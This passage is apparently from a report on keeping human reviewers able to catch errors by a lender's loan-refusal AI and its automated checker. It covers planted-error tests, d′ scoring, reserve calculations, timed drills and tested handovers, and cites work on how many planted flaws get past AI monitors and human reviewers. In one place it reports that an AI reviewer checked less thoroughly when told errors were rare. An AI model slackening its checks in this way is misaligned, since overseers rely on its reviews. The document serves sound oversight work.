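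The result depends on several assumptions. People and the checker use separate evidence, so each can partly replace the other. Skill fades by 15% a period unless practice or training replaces it, and a failed checker contributes nothing. The organization foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so carelessness does not cause the result. An organization that bore only 30% of the harm would keep less skill, and with the medium checker it would catch 23% of errors at the first failure instead of 50%. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration. If a tool makes an expert's judgment more useful instead of replacing it, or if training is cheap enough, the skill might not shrink.

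The strong checker is still worth buying on average. Over the long run, the organization that has it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. A lender that can't accept such bad periods has to set a separate minimum for them. In the simulation, requiring people to be able to catch half the errors unaided at all times raised costs by about 15% for the organization with the strong checker and didn't raise them for the others.

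### A test with known answers

To set a minimum, the lender has to measure what its judges can do without either AI. It gives them new cases with established answers and withholds the AI's reasons and the checker's verdict. The judges read the original documents and mark each refusal as right or wrong.

The lender knows whether a refusal was right in only a few cases, but it can create wrong refusals by planting errors. It takes an old loan that clearly met its policy and that the borrower repaid, then writes a refusal based on a deliberate misreading of the accounts. For correct refusals, it can use applications that an outside underwriter agrees it should have turned down.

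*Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on financial documents, provides five useful errors to plant: a figure from an out-of-date period, a year-to-date figure, another company's figure, swapped digits and the wrong numerator in a ratio. The lender could use all five and add a refusal that wrongly leaves out an insurance payment.

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so the lender should also include real mistakes that complaints have uncovered. It should keep replacing the cases, because anyone who remembers the bakery will look for an insurance payment straight away. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, recommends keeping test cases confidential and changing them regularly.

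People may also check more carefully in a test than at work. In the experiment on financial documents, the AI reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true figure was 30%. Similarly, people in the Berlin experiments gradually checked less when the inspector before them made almost no mistakes. A test in which half the refusals are wrong therefore shows what the judges can do when they are alert.

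To see what they do on an ordinary day, the lender can add a few planted refusals to their normal work. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies developing AI measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. Even a careful reading of those 50 reveals little about flaws in the rest. At the lender, the manager's boss would keep the list of planted refusals and make sure that no letter goes to a real applicant.

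### Separating skill from suspicion

A judge who calls every refusal wrong will catch all the wrong ones, so the lender has to count false alarms as well as misses. Psychologists combine the two in a score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong refusals that a judge marks as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of right refusals that the judge also marks as wrong. The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1. d′ measures how different right and wrong refusals look to the judge, and it is 0 for a judge who can't tell them apart.

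A judge who catches 80% of wrong refusals and raises false alarms on 10% of right ones scores 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. A colleague who catches 95% but raises false alarms on 32% scores 1.64 + 0.47, or 2.11. The colleague catches more mistakes only because she is more willing to call any refusal wrong, and she is no better at telling right refusals from wrong ones.

The lender can score its automated checker in the same way. If the judges and the checker use separate evidence, the square of their combined score should equal the sum of the squares of their separate scores. Judges who score 2 alone and a checker that scores 3 alone should together score about 3.6, the square root of 4 + 9. If they score only 3 together, the judges are adding nothing, perhaps because they defer to the checker or rely on the same evidence. Gan and Gan also recommend retesting the checker on current work, because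 its score can fall long before anyone declares an outage.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Suppose the checker's supplier goes out of business, and the three judges have to check refusals themselves. The manager wants them to catch 80% of wrong refusals while raising false alarms on at most 10% of right ones. That requires a d′ of 2.12, or 4.51 when squared.

People with no training in the task would still catch a few mistakes. If their d′² is 0.25, they would catch about 22% at the same false-alarm rate. The judges must supply the remaining skill, which is 4.51 − 0.25, or about 4.26.

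That is enough for the first day, but skill fades while the lender trains more people or finds another checker. Gan and Gan's rule sets how much an organization must hold when the interruption begins:

starting reserve = required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to count. Suppose 90% survives each quarter and new training takes three quarters to count. The judges must then meet the target for three quarters while losing skill twice, so the starting reserve is 4.26 ÷ 0.9², or about 5.26. Adding back the 0.25 gives a d′² of 5.51 and a d′ of 2.35. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a team with that d′ catches about 86% of wrong refusals.

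| Quarter | Caught if the team starts at 4.26 | Caught if the team starts at 5.26 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 86% |
| Second | 77% | 83% |
| Third | 74% | 80% |

A team that barely meets the target on the first day will be below it three months later, and any promised retraining will come too late.

The rule is simple arithmetic, so its results are only as reliable as its inputs. All the inputs here are invented, and q is the hardest to know. The team would need to catch 83% on the first day if 95% survived each quarter, and 91% if only 80% survived.

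The rule is also pessimistic in assuming that checking refusals by hand during the interruption does nothing to maintain the judges' skill, although they would be practicing every day. The lender can hold a smaller reserve if it expects a new checker within the first quarter or has another judge about to finish training. But a team of three doesn't lose skill in smooth steps of 10%, and a large part of the reserve may disappear at once if the best judge resigns.

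The manager could also lower the standard by letting the judges raise false alarms on 20% of right refusals instead of 10%. The judges could then still catch 80% of the wrong refusals with a skill of about 2.58 instead of 4.26. The lender would waste time reopening twice as many sound decisions, but it might accept that for a few months.

### How many cases the test needs

A score based on a few cases is mostly luck. For a team that catches 86% of wrong refusals with 10% false alarms, on a test with *n* wrong refusals and *n* right ones, the standard error of d′ is about √(5.3 ÷ *n*). This comes from the standard formula that Gan and Gan use. The table converts it into a 95% range for the share of wrong refusals that the team can really catch.

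| Wrong refusals + right refusals | Standard error of d′ | Share the team can really catch, at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 25 | 0.46 | 56–98% |
| 66 + 66 | 0.28 | 69–95% |
| 100 + 100 | 0.23 | 73–94% |
| 410 + 410 | 0.11 | 80–90% |

To be fairly sure that the team is above 80%, the lender would need about 820 cases. At two hours each, they would take 1,640 hours, nearly a full working year for one person, which is more time than any lender with twelve staff will spend on this.

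The lender already pays for 132 difficult practice cases a year, which the three judges decide between them. If all of these were refusals with known answers, and half of the refusals were wrong, the test would match the second row of the table. A year's cases could then show that the team had fallen to 50%, but they couldn't confirm that it was still above 80%.

Shorter cases would narrow the range. A case that shows only a few payments and asks how to treat them might take 15 minutes, so 820 would take 205 hours, or about 68 hours for each judge. But a short case leaves out the work of finding the odd payment in a year of bank statements. The lender should use both kinds and report the scores separately.

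None of this is precise enough to rank individuals. One judge's 44 practice cases in a year, split evenly, would leave a range of about 54% to 98%. Another reason to keep such scores out of performance reviews, according to Tavantzis and colleagues, is that people may stop admitting what they don't understand. Each judge should still hear which cases they got wrong so they can improve.

The lender will have even more trouble measuring how fast skill fades. Losing 10% of the reserve in a quarter would lower d′ by only about 0.11, half the standard error of a test with 200 cases. The lender would have to combine several years of results to estimate q, and until then q will be a guess.

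### Reconstructing a decision against the clock

The d′ score shows whether the judges can recognize a wrong refusal. It doesn't show whether the team can find out why the AI refused, or how long that would take. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their model leaves out time.

A reconstruction drill covers both. The manager's boss chooses a past refusal, starts a timer and asks the team what information the AI had, which version was running, what decided the outcome and whether the lender should have approved the loan. The team gets the records but not the AI's paragraph of reasons. To mark the answer, the boss has to know the real cause. One way to know it is to ask the supplier to run a copy of an old application with one payment deliberately misclassified, and to store the result in a test copy of the log.

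The team passes only if it finds the right cause, leaves evidence that someone else could follow, and finishes before the deadline. A team that quickly reported weak cash flow as the cause would fail if the real cause was the misclassified payment.

The drill should record hours worked separately from days elapsed. Suppose the team does nine hours of work but takes eight working days, four of them spent waiting for the supplier to explain a code. If the deadline is five days, more practice for the underwriters won't fix the problem. The lender needs a written key to the codes, or a contract that requires the supplier to answer within a day.

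Two drills a year would be reasonable for a team this size. One could be held while the data analyst or the reconstructor is away, and the other soon after a model update. A third, much shorter exercise could use a loan frozen on suspicion of fraud, with an answer due by the end of the day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends timing how long it takes to halt the system. The reconstructor is allowed to pause a whole type of decision, so the lender should find out whether she can do it herself within ten minutes or has to wait for the systems specialist.

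The drills needn't delay lending. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people reconstruct an AI's output in a separate workspace while the live work continues. They warn that an organization may then postpone the learning indefinitely, so someone has to be responsible for completing it. The manager's boss should set the drill dates, since the manager will always have more urgent work for the same people.

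### Testing a handover

Even if a departing data analyst spends her final two weeks writing excellent notes, her successor may be unable to use them. Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which the people taking over must demonstrate their understanding before anyone relies on them. They must find and combine the right expertise, explain what their knowledge covers, apply it, and identify the questions that remain open. If they can't, the people handing over explain what was missing and test them again.

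They contrast this with several commercial products that pass a customer's conversation from an AI to a person. That person receives the history or a summary, but the documentation describes no test of whether that person understood it.

The lender could give the analyst's successor a disputed refusal he hasn't seen. He would have to retrieve the right model version with the systems specialist, rerun it with one payment changed, and explain what the result does and doesn't prove. He should also be able to list the codes that the supplier has never explained. The analyst would watch without helping and go through the successor's mistakes afterwards. If the successor failed, he would try a different case a few days later.

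This works only if the analyst is still there to explain. People sometimes leave without notice, so the lender should give the same test once a year to her stand-in, the systems specialist.

Zhu and colleagues have not tried the method with a real team, and they caution that a good explanation doesn't prove complete understanding. People can rehearse an answer, so the successor needs an unfamiliar case. Passing also gives him no authority, so the manager still has to grant him access to the records and tell the supplier to answer his questions.

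### Warning signs and what to do about them

Tests and drills happen only a few times a year, and skill can fade in between. Tavantzis and colleagues collected signs of this that programmers have noticed in themselves and their teams: reviews become shallower, faults take longer to fix, and people paste an error message into a chatbot before forming any idea of what caused it.

Another sign is that reviewers hardly ever overrule the AI. The ICO expects organizations to log each time a reviewer does so, and why. The lender can compare that log with the AI's known error rate. If tests suggest that 5% of the AI's refusals are wrong, then about ten of the 200 refusals the judges have reviewed were wrong. Judges who catch 80% of the errors should have overruled about eight. If they overruled none, they probably weren't checking.

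| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrules the AI, though tests show that it makes mistakes | People approve its decisions without checking | Have them record a decision before they see the AI's, and plant some wrong refusals |
| Reviews get faster, but the cases are no easier | Reviewers have too many cases or too much trust in the AI | Reduce the caseload and recheck a sample |
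| Scores with the checker hold up while unaided scores fall | Skill is fading, and the checker hides it | Add unaided practice now, while the checker still works |
| People and the checker together score no better than the checker alone | People defer to it or use the same evidence | Give them the original documents and hide the checker's verdict until they have decided |
| The checker's own score falls on current cases | The applications have changed, or an update has made it worse | Treat it as an outage and have the judges check the affected decisions |
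| Disputes take longer to explain each quarter | Someone has lost track of how the system works, or the supplier has become slower | Run a timed drill to find the slow step |
| Everyone sends hard cases to the same person | The others have stopped trying | Assign the next few to the others and have her review their answers |
| The practice log is complete but contains no scores | The lender is measuring attendance | Score the last quarter's cases |

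The manager's boss should decide in advance how to respond to each result, and choose mild responses for uncertain ones. Even if the judges held the full reserve of 5.26 all year, they would score below 2.12 on a year's practice cases about one year in five through bad luck alone. A score that low is too weak a reason to remove a judge, but it justifies scheduling more unaided cases, because a few extra hours of practice would cost the lender less than waiting another year to find out whether the decline was real.
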